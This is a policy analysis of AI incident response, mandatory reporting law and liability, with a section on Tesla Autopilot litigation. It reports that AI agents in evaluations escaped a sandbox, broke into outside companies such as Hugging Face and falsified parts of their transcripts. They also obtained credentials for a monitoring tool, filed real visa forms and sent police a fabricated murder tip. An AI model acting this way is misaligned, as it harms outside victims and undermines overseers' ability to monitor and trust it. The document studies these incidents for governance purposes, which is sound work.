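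The material included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. This was too much for three people to read, so the investigators had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the analysis. These agents made errors, some of which went unnoticed for a while. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the analysing agents had presented a misleading picture. During the incident, agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

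For a study of incident response, the most important limit is that the investigators did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned changes. Events in May and after 13 July were also out of scope. The investigators could explain what hundreds of agents did in one week, but nobody outside OpenAI has published a comparable investigation of why its staff let the tests continue, so the public has to rely on the company's own account of that.

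### Anthropic's visa forms and false police tip

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during earlier tests. It had found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

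On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed several other, less serious kinds of unintended action, including the submission of sensitive forms on real websites. Cross's *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (2026) reports that Claude agents filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department after practice versions of the website failed to load. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026), the agents filed one in May and nineteen in August, and the department had processed none of them when they came to light.

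The false tip concerned a real unsolved murder in Philadelphia. Anthropic had assigned a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July, it came across a police appeal for information and reported having seen someone who matched the suspect's description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model was instructed not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but nobody had thought to rule out ordinary forms.

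Anthropic found the tip in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police system had flagged it as spam, so no detective followed it up. Luck, rather than any safeguard of Anthropic's, limited the harm. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This condition was stricter than OpenAI's in early July, when OpenAI resumed testing after repairing the flaws it knew about.

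### Three different delays

How quickly a company responds depends on when it detects the problem, tells the people affected and tells the public. The figures below are counted from the day of the harmful act or from the start of the break-in.

| Event | Provider detects it | Those affected hear from the provider | Public hears from the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | 8 days | 9 days | 10 days |
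| False police tip, 18 July | 72 days | At most 83 days | 83 days |
| First visa application, May | At most 161 days | At most 161 days | At least 131 days |
| Fourth Claude break-in, January | At least 182 days | At most 251 days | At least 221 days |

OpenAI was much faster than Anthropic on every measure, but it was dealing with a far larger attack that the victim had already made public. Anthropic's cases left few visible traces, and the company found them only because it searched for them. Penalising it for slow detection without crediting it for the search would discourage other companies from checking their old transcripts.

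Better monitoring shortens the time to detection but makes little difference to the time between detection and notification, which depends on having a contact and permission to use it. For the police tip, notification came at most 11 days after detection. That still seems long for a one-page form with the recipient's name on it, and a murder investigation could go in the wrong direction in less time.

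A provider can reasonably tell the public later than the victim, because it may need to keep a software flaw quiet until the software's maker has fixed it. There is seldom a good reason to delay telling the victim, who may need the information to respond. Hugging Face, for instance, could have used OpenAI's records to work out which keys to replace. A provider can send a short warning at once and correct it later. Hugging Face did much the same for its users, advising them to replace their access keys before it knew whose models had attacked it.

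### OpenAI's response and the federal guidance

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance for companies that train or test highly capable agents. It uses the term "super intelligence" for such systems and sets out ten practices in five stages.

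It defines a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and which compromise the operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task or its means of human oversight. Cases where an attacker tricks an agent into misbehaving do not count, because the attacker instructed the agent. A control incident does not have to harm an outsider.

Under this definition, OpenAI had a control incident by 26 May, when agents got around the block on internet access. A company that counted only harm to outsiders might have recorded the crash of 4 July as a near miss or even a technical fault. The false police tip is harder to classify because it broke no explicit instruction, but most people would say that a ban on destructive submissions implies a ban on inventing evidence. Whether the tip was "significant" depends on whether one judges the act or its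 actual effect, and the definition allows either.

OpenAI could not have followed guidance that did not yet exist, but the five stages are still a useful test of its response.

| Stage | What companies should do | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Build technical controls and get staff ready | Let agents that were supposed to be isolated share a service and a login |
| Detect | Monitor for unexpected activity and protect the monitors | Had suitable monitors but did not run them on these tests |
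| Respond | Keep evidence and shut down undesired activity | Kept the crashed service's data, but let the run continue on 27 June |
| Recover | Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Resumed on 7 July without understanding the cause, but far more cautiously after 20 July |
| Report | Tell affected parties, the government and the public | Told Hugging Face a day after the alert and the public a day later |

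OpenAI was poorly prepared. The guidance recommends that companies limit communication between agents to intended channels and assume that agents will often find flaws in security controls. OpenAI had treated its sandbox as secure, but one shared service was enough to undermine it. The guidance also recommends severity scores and drills. A drill in deciding whether to stop a hacking test that was producing hacking alerts might have prepared staff for 27 June.

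The security tool detected a problem twice, but people acted on it only once. The incident also shows why it matters to protect the monitors, which is a newer concern. Agents falsified parts of their own records, and on 19 July they obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's monitoring tool.

Recovery in early July was the clearest failure. After 20 July, OpenAI approved models' return to service case by case and restricted their network access, which is much closer to what the agencies recommend.

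OpenAI handled reporting better than the other stages once it knew what had happened. Its description of the initial response mentions Hugging Face, JFrog and other affected services but no government agency, though it may have told one. It is unclear whether the law required a report, and European rules may not cover the research model, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic briefed the White House on its October cases. The White House then demanded that AI companies disclose unauthorised agent behaviour immediately and called this "not optional", which seems inconsistent with the voluntary guidance from three federal agencies in the same month.

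### What the guidance offers victims

A fair criticism of the guidance is that it neglects victims. It is mainly for companies whose agents cause incidents. Only one of its ten practices, "Coordinate with Affected Parties", is specifically about victims, and none of the titles mentions repairing the damage or paying for it. However, companies that run agents are best placed to prevent incidents, and the guidance recommends a channel for outsiders to report problems to them.

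Hugging Face first tried to investigate more than 17,000 recorded actions with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. A smaller company without the staff or hardware for this might have been unable to continue its investigation. Providers could prevent that by arranging emergency access for victims in advance, much as a robotaxi company can give dispatchers a direct line.

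On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack and provide $100 million of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report a month later. It also admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work. This help is useful, but OpenAI decided what to offer. A victim that wants compensation for staff time, replacing keys and rebuilding servers has to negotiate for it or rely on liability law.

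## Which AI incidents the law requires companies to report

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest AI models to report certain incidents, but state officials said the break-in at Hugging Face did not qualify. OpenAI notified the European Union of the break-in, although lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

The United States has no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour by an AI system. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) describes other rules that cover some incidents. Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when certain kinds of personal data leak. A company that finds alarming behaviour during a test, with no leak and no effect on investors, may not have to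 tell anyone.

Five more specific duties apply to AI systems or soon will. The oldest is Standing General Order 2021-01, which NHTSA issued in June 2021. It covers crashes of self-driving cars and of cars that steer and control their speed while a person supervises.

California's SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines by the very large amount of computing used to train them. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law take effect at the start of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), both require reports within 72 hours, a shorter deadline than California's, but use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident.

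The other two duties are in the EU AI Act. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are broadly the most powerful models that can do many kinds of task. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants.

| | Crash-reporting order | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Makers and operators of the cars | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models | Providers of models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
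| Trigger | A crash with the system on, or on within the previous 30 seconds | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Serious incident | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 5 days, or monthly for minor robotaxi crashes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Recipient | NHTSA | California Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT, a new state office | EU AI Office | National regulators or the AI Office |
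| Publicity | NHTSA publishes the data, with some details withheld | Reports confidential, yearly summary | Yearly report by the office | No routine publication | No routine publication |
| Maximum penalty | About $28,000 a day per violation, up to about $139 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Set nationally, or as for Article 55 if the AI Office is in charge |

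Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the definitions behind these triggers. A critical safety incident in California is one of four things:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
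- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The EU definition of a serious incident has a much lower threshold for harm. It covers a single death or serious harm to one person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment.

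The deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its systems badly can report later. Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false tip to police, but even if the tip had been reportable under SB 53, those days would not have counted toward the deadline.

### When Article 73 takes effect

Article 73 of the EU AI Act formally applies from 2 August 2026, but its incident-reporting duty will have no practical effect until December 2027 at the earliest.

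The reason is the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley, a law firm. It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, in Chapter III of the Act, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Article 73 is in a different chapter, and the amendments did not change its text or starting date. But it applies only to providers of high-risk systems, and the article that defines which systems are high-risk is in Chapter III.

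The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), held while the amendments were still a proposal, explained that duties outside the postponed sections may already apply, but that nobody is subject to them because no system yet counts as high-risk. The Commission gave the example of Article 86, on explaining decisions to the people they affect, but the same reasoning fits Article 73, on reporting serious incidents.

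Even after those dates, a system already on the market comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030. A private company's hiring tool from 2026 could therefore discriminate for years without its provider having to report it.

The Commission was supposed to issue guidance on Article 73 by August 2025. It published a draft that September, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that the final version had not appeared by September 2026. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the draft treats an indirect causal link as sufficient. For example, an incident would have to be reported if an AI system misread a scan and a doctor then made a harmful decision based on it. A&O Shearman points out that interference with fundamental rights would have to be reported only if it was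 significant and on a large scale. A hiring tool's unfair rejection of one applicant would not be enough.

### Four events under the five duties

The table assumes that every duty is in full effect, including the RAISE Act and Article 73, and that the EU has jurisdiction.

| Event | Crash-reporting order | SB 53 and RAISE Act | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hugging Face intrusion | No | No, according to California | Disputed, but OpenAI notified the EU | No |
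| Claude's visa applications | No | No | Probably not | No |
| A robotaxi crash that puts someone in hospital | Yes, within 5 days | No | No | No |
| A suicide after long chatbot use | No | Probably not | Yes, if the provider reasonably suspects a link | Probably not |

The order covers the robotaxi crash, the easiest case, because the car was driving itself and somebody needed hospital treatment. SB 53, the RAISE Act and Article 55 do not cover it, because software that only drives a car is not a general-purpose model, and the AI Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle safety laws. The order applies only to crashes, so a company need not report a car that just blocks a street, as Waymo's did in the power cut of December 2025.

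None of the reporting requirements covers the visa applications. The State Department said its systems were never compromised, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). Nobody was hurt, and filling in a real form when the practice version fails to load hardly counts as deceiving the developer. Hoefer considers the episode a good match for a control incident under the voluntary federal guidance, but that guidance doesn't require companies to report anything.

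In the suicide case, a chatbot that encouraged the user's plans could meet the EU definition even though other causes contributed, because the definition includes the words "directly or indirectly leads to". The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models gives providers ten days to report a death once they reasonably suspect a link to their model, though a provider may first hear of the death from a lawsuit. Article 73 probably does not apply because an ordinary chatbot is not on the list of high-risk systems.

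One death is far below California's catastrophic threshold, and a chatbot that gives terrible advice in an ordinary conversation is not out of its developer's control in any usual sense. From July 2027, a separate California law on companion chatbots will require companies to report each year how often their chatbots referred users to crisis services, but not how many users died.

### Why California and the EU received different answers

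On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson later added that SB 53 was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Neither said which part of the definition excluded the hack.

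The law's wording explains most of the gap. Three of the four categories require actual harm, and the hack caused no injuries and nothing near $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers deception of the developer. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes the gap partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations, but that exclusion applies only to evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack.

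In July, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the remaining conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the agents might have used deceptive techniques, but there was no public evidence yet that the agents had tried to hide their actions. The hardest condition to satisfy was a materially increased catastrophic risk, since the damage was limited and far from mass injury.

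The evidence of deception became stronger 16 days after Snow spoke, when METR published an investigation which found that agents had falsified parts of some transcripts. California's answer is still defensible, but it now depends almost entirely on what counts as a materially increased risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a regulator often cannot judge this without the information a report would contain.

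The AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not clearly cover the hack either. Fischer and Presta note that the hack caused no death, no disruption of critical infrastructure and arguably no serious harm to property. However, the EU code of practice gives providers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. OpenAI has signed the code. The Commission has also said in non-binding guidelines that cybersecurity breaches can be serious incidents.

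In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Notifying the AI Office was the cautious choice for OpenAI either way, because the Office would soon be able to enforce these rules, from 2 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

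Fischer and Presta report that the AI Office then judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) calls this the first test of the rules. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers Anthropic and that lawyers dispute the Act's scope.

A European Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* adds that the law does not make clear how severe an incident has to be before a company must report it.

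OpenAI now wants California to tighten SB 53 by also requiring companies to report conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also wants the law to go beyond reporting. The proposed wording would cover the Hugging Face intrusion, but companies would still not have to report the visa applications or the false police tip, because neither involved breaking into anything.

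### What the crash reports have produced

The crash-reporting order has been in effect for more than five years. Between July 2021 and mid-May 2022, companies reported 392 crashes involving driver assistance and 130 involving automated driving. Nobody was injured in 108 of the 130 automated-driving crashes.

NHTSA uses the reports mainly to decide what to investigate. In October 2024 it opened an investigation of about 2.4 million Teslas because of four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare and fog. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian, but each might have looked like bad luck on its own. The order also gave NHTSA grounds to fine Cruise for omitting from its reports that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. In August 2025 the agency began examining why Tesla had submitted many reports months after the crashes.

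NHTSA loosened its crash-reporting rules in June 2025. Companies now have five days instead of one to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash merely because a vehicle needed towing, and they have to report minor robotaxi crashes only if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. The five-day deadline still gives NHTSA time to act and makes the first report more likely to be accurate. But because companies now have to report fewer crashes, a fall in the number of reports after June 2025 does not show that the cars became safer.

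It is tempting to rank companies by their number of crashes. Tesla accounted for 273 of the 392 driver-assistance crashes in the first set of data, or 70%. But the order does not require companies to report how far their cars drove with the system on, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company has 60 crashes in 60 million miles and another has 6 crashes in 1 million miles:

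60 / 60 = 1 crash per million miles

6 / 1 = 6 crashes per million miles

The company with a tenth of the crashes has six times the crash rate. Even rates can mislead, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Companies also differ in how many of their cars' crashes they hear about. Tesla's cars can send crash data to the company automatically, while some other makers depend on customers to report crashes.

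Reports about AI agents will have the same weakness unless regulators also collect the number of agent runs and the number the company checked. A company that searched none of its transcripts would have nothing to report, and would look safer than Anthropic in any table of incidents.

### Near misses and independent investigations

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends that the law require companies to report near misses. It also recommends that the law cover models during training, evaluation and internal use. According to GovAI, the public has learned about recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators and the companies involved.

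The Hugging Face case is a good argument for requiring companies to report near misses. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 26 May, and one of the company's teams noticed at about that time. Under a near-miss rule with SB 53's 15-day deadline, OpenAI would have had to tell California by 10 June, a month before the break-in. A regulator might not have stopped the tests, but somebody at OpenAI would have had to write and sign an account of what had happened, and so would probably have had to ask why. But OpenAI's staff would first have had to recognise the event as a near miss, and on 27 June other staff there decided that similar behaviour was tolerable.

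Near misses also provide more data. Suppose serious incidents happen twice a year on average, and the underlying danger then doubles. The next year might bring four incidents, but chance alone would produce four or more in 14% of years even at the old level of danger. If there were also 100 near misses a year, a jump to 200 would be too large to attribute to chance. Staff becoming better at reporting could also cause such a jump, so a regulator would need to look at what the reports describe as well as how many there are.

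Sidhu and colleagues found that other high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, but that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The EU's arrangements cover near misses only indirectly. Under the code of practice, once harm has happened and a provider reports a serious incident, the report should include any patterns connected with the incident, such as data on near misses.

GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to investigate but excluded its own response from the investigation, and no rule in California or the EU would have required it to do more. Arnold and Llerena point out that US state laws require little beyond the date of an incident and a short summary. The EU code calls for the provider itself to write a root cause analysis and a final report within 60 days of resolving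 the incident.

GovAI also recommends requiring companies to preserve specified data, make it easier to trace an agent to whoever runs it, and plan repairs that a regulator could check. These measures would help an outside investigator. Tracing could have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker sooner. GovAI also wants companies to share what they learn across the industry. This seems worthwhile, because Anthropic found break-ins by its own models after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look.

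### Volume, secrecy, security and cost

The most practical objection is that regulators would receive more reports than they could handle. AI models often cheat on tests, and some definitions of a near miss would include every attempt to cheat. If one in 100,000 of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched contained a near miss, that company alone would send about 4,800 reports. At two hours per report, about six people would need a year to read them.

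A regulator could avoid this by requiring prompt reports only for a short list of events, such as an agent getting onto the internet from an isolated test. Companies could summarise the rest periodically. Arnold and Llerena recommend letting companies combine and anonymise some reports. California already requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Near misses could go into the same document.

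Companies also worry that reports will reveal trade secrets. SB 53 addresses this by exempting reports from public records requests and requiring officials to consider trade secrets and security before sharing them. As a result, outsiders cannot check whether the law is working. The state's first yearly report to the legislature on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It may contain very little if no event has met the threshold.

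The security objection is stronger, because a detailed report may describe an unrepaired software flaw, and a government database of such reports would attract hackers. This is a good reason to leave technical details out of the first notice and store them separately. It does not justify withholding the notice, which need only include the affected organisation's name and the kind of access the agent had.

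Reporting also takes time from the engineers who are trying to contain the problem. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice at once and a fuller report later, and Article 73 already allows an incomplete first report. Waiting for complete findings can also cause problems. After one of OpenAI's agents broke into the statistics portal of Australia's health insurance scheme, the company waited a month and then emailed a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. It later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

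Requiring companies to report the incidents they find can also discourage them from looking. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that the RAISE Act gives some organisations an incentive to avoid reporting, and they recommend making reports less burdensome to submit. A minimum standard for monitoring would address the problem more directly, because a company could no longer report fewer incidents by checking fewer transcripts.

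### When a frank report becomes evidence

A useful incident report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company's lawyers may therefore advise its engineers to write as little as the law allows.

Existing laws offer companies that report incidents limited protection. California's SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's Public Records Act, so journalists and plaintiffs cannot obtain them that way. The exemption alone does not prevent a plaintiff from asking a court to order the company to hand over its copy. The European Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal cautions that it is not yet clear whether this will hold in practice.

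GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) similarly proposes protecting developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. The protection could be narrow, keeping the report itself out of court but leaving victims free to prove the same facts from logs, emails and witnesses. A regulator could also waive its own fine when a company reports promptly and fully.

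A broad version would protect the company from claims for the harm itself. That would be a mistake, because Hugging Face would have to pay for the damage from OpenAI's tests merely because OpenAI had reported the incident. OpenAI would also have less financial reason to prevent the next break-in.

In aviation, a limited promise of leniency has shown that it can be enough to get people to report safety problems. Since 1976, US pilots, air traffic controllers and other aviation staff have been able to report confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it and removes names before sharing reports. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a penalty. The system has received more than two million reports.

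The promise does not cover crimes or accidents, and it does not protect anyone from a lawsuit by an injured passenger. The National Transportation Safety Board, an independent agency, investigates accidents without assigning legal blame. Federal law prevents plaintiffs from using the Board's conclusions as evidence in a claim for damages, but they can use much of the factual material. Aviation therefore gets candid near-miss reports and independent investigations, and victims can still sue.

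AI companies could not simply copy the aviation system, which mainly protects individuals who fear for their licences. The proposed AI safe harbours would instead protect companies from large damages. Anonymity is also harder when only a few companies train the most powerful models. For example, anyone who read a report about 1,200 agents sharing a secret message board would soon guess which company's agents they were. NASA also has no power to punish pilots, while California's Office of Emergency Services may pass the reports it receives to other parts of government.

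The idea of two channels does transfer to AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and discusses both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. The law could require AI companies to report harm and the most serious near misses, while a neutral body took confidential reports of everything else from individual employees. An engineer who had seen the message board in May could have used the confidential channel without first persuading a manager that the message board mattered.

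### Voluntary incident databases

Several organisations record AI incidents but have no legal power to demand reports. Sidhu and colleagues describe the main ones. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public and includes alleged harms and near harms. The AIAAIC Repository also takes public submissions and covers controversies as well as incidents. The OECD's monitor searches reputable news media for reports of harm.

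These databases include events that none of the five legal duties cover, such as a scam that uses a cloned voice or a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match. They are open to researchers and do not depend on companies disclosing their own incidents. Outside reports also reveal problems that automated monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

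The main weakness of news-based databases is that they contain only what somebody outside the company has noticed. The visa applications began in May 2026 but could not have entered such a database before October, when Anthropic disclosed them. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and that Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked for a comment. If the newspaper had not heard about the hacking, the databases might still have no record of it.

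News coverage also varies for reasons unrelated to danger. A robotaxi that hits a dog in San Francisco may get more attention than a faulty benefits system in a small town, and reporters lose interest in a kind of failure once it becomes familiar. The databases also differ in what they count. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether the same failure in many places is one incident or several, and how to count harm that one model spreads across many people. If an update makes a chatbot flatter millions of users, a database might record one incident, a few hundred or none.

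Test designers can therefore find good examples in the databases, but the databases are a poor basis for judging whether AI is becoming safer. Insurers need to know how often a loss occurs as well as what it looks like, and they cannot get the frequency from these databases.

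## American lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot and ChatGPT

In the United States, a person harmed by an AI system usually has to sue the company behind it to get compensation. The company may argue that nobody could have predicted what the system did, but this defence seldom succeeds on its own. Courts ask whether the company could have foreseen the general kind of harm, and in some claims they do not consider whether it was careless.

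The most advanced case concerns Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash and ordered it to pay about $243 million. Tesla has appealed. The lawsuits over chatbots raise similar questions, but courts have decided much less about them.

### What a claimant has to prove

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates that sort of loss.

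A defendant can be liable without having foreseen the exact event. OpenAI cannot know which sentence ChatGPT will write to a particular user, but it knows that some people in crisis talk to the chatbot about suicide, so it can foresee that a bad answer might contribute to a death. A defendant can still escape liability if something very strange happens between its conduct and the harm. In the Autopilot case, the claimants argued that a driver's carelessness would excuse Tesla only if it was "highly unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre".

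Product liability is often strict, which means that the maker is liable for harm caused by a defect whether or not it was careless. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which sent the Autopilot case to trial, sets out two tests that Florida courts use for a defective design:

- Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when people use it as intended or in another foreseeable way.
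- Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving that design out made the product unreasonably dangerous.

A product can also be defective because of its warnings. The claimant has to show that the warning was inadequate and that this caused the injury. A maker does not have to warn about a danger that is obvious or that the user already knows about.

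These tests make it hard for a maker to defend itself by arguing that its software is unpredictable. An ordinary consumer expects a car to behave consistently, so erratic behaviour may help to prove a defect. However, Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the maker built the product, and makers do not have to build products that are incapable of causing injury.

### The Hand formula when the probability is unknown

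For negligence, the classic way to decide whether a precaution was worth taking comes from Learned Hand, an American judge who ruled in 1947 on a barge that had broken loose from its moorings. Omitting a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss that it would remove and L is the size of the loss. If a precaution costs $1 million and would remove a 2% chance of a $100 million loss, it is worth 0.02 × $100 million = $2 million. Leaving it out is careless.

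Often nobody knows the probability, which this example sets at 2%. The formula still gives a break-even probability, B / L, which is 1% here, and a jury only has to decide whether the actual probability was above that. If all the plausible estimates are between 2% and 10%, the company should have acted. Cases are hard when the plausible range includes 1%.

In such a case the company can often find out more. Suppose the true figure is equally likely to be 0.2% or 3.8%, and a $100,000 study would show which.

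| Choice | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 × $0.2 million + 0.5 × $3.8 million = $2 million |
| Take the precaution at once | $1 million |
| Do the study, and take the precaution only if the risk is high | $0.1 million + 0.5 × $1 million + 0.5 × $0.2 million = $0.7 million |

Doing nothing is the worst choice, even though the company does not know the probability. A company that chose not to run a cheap study may therefore have been careless in that choice too.

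This reasoning does not work for a kind of failure that nobody has imagined. The claimant also has to prove the case, so if no evidence shows that the risk was above the break-even point, the company will probably win. Records of earlier failures and near misses are therefore valuable to claimants. Juries rarely do these calculations explicitly, and many people dislike putting a price on a death, but lawyers on both sides argue about the same three quantities.

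### The crash on Card Sound Road

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S along Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot was steering and limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph. Then he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign where the road ended at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

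According to the district court's order, the car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash and displayed a visual alert. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking.

McGee told the emergency operator he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. He knew he was responsible for driving even with Autopilot on, but he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked car.

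Tesla's records showed that the driver had received 23 "strikeouts" in three months, in which the car withdraws Autopilot because the driver is inattentive. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and then resumed using Autopilot. On this trip, he had already received one strikeout and was one warning away from a second. Tesla had recorded the misuse but had not significantly restricted his use of Autopilot.

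### The claims against Tesla

The claimants criticised three features of the design: Autopilot worked on roads for which Tesla had not intended it, it judged a driver's attention by the force of their hands on the steering wheel, and the car did not brake for hazards outside its lane.

Tesla (2025) replied in a post-trial motion that no car in the world in 2019 could have prevented this crash. This reply answers the third criticism better than it answers the others. General Motors already sold Super Cruise, a rival system that worked only on suitable roads. In 2017 the National Transportation Safety Board had recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers' attention more effectively. Tesla told drivers in its owner's manual to use the steering feature only on highways and limited-access roads, so it evidently knew of the limitation,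 but its software did not restrict the feature to those roads.

However, the criticism about which roads Autopilot could be used on has the weakest link to the crash. The claimants' own experts accepted that without Autopilot, McGee could still have pressed the accelerator, dropped his phone and hit the Tahoe. They argued that Autopilot had made him complacent, and that he would probably have paid more attention without it. The criticism of how the car monitored the driver fits the facts better. Tesla pointed out that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel in the last 20 seconds, but he was looking at the floor at the time. If anything, this supports the claimants' view that a camera would have worked better.

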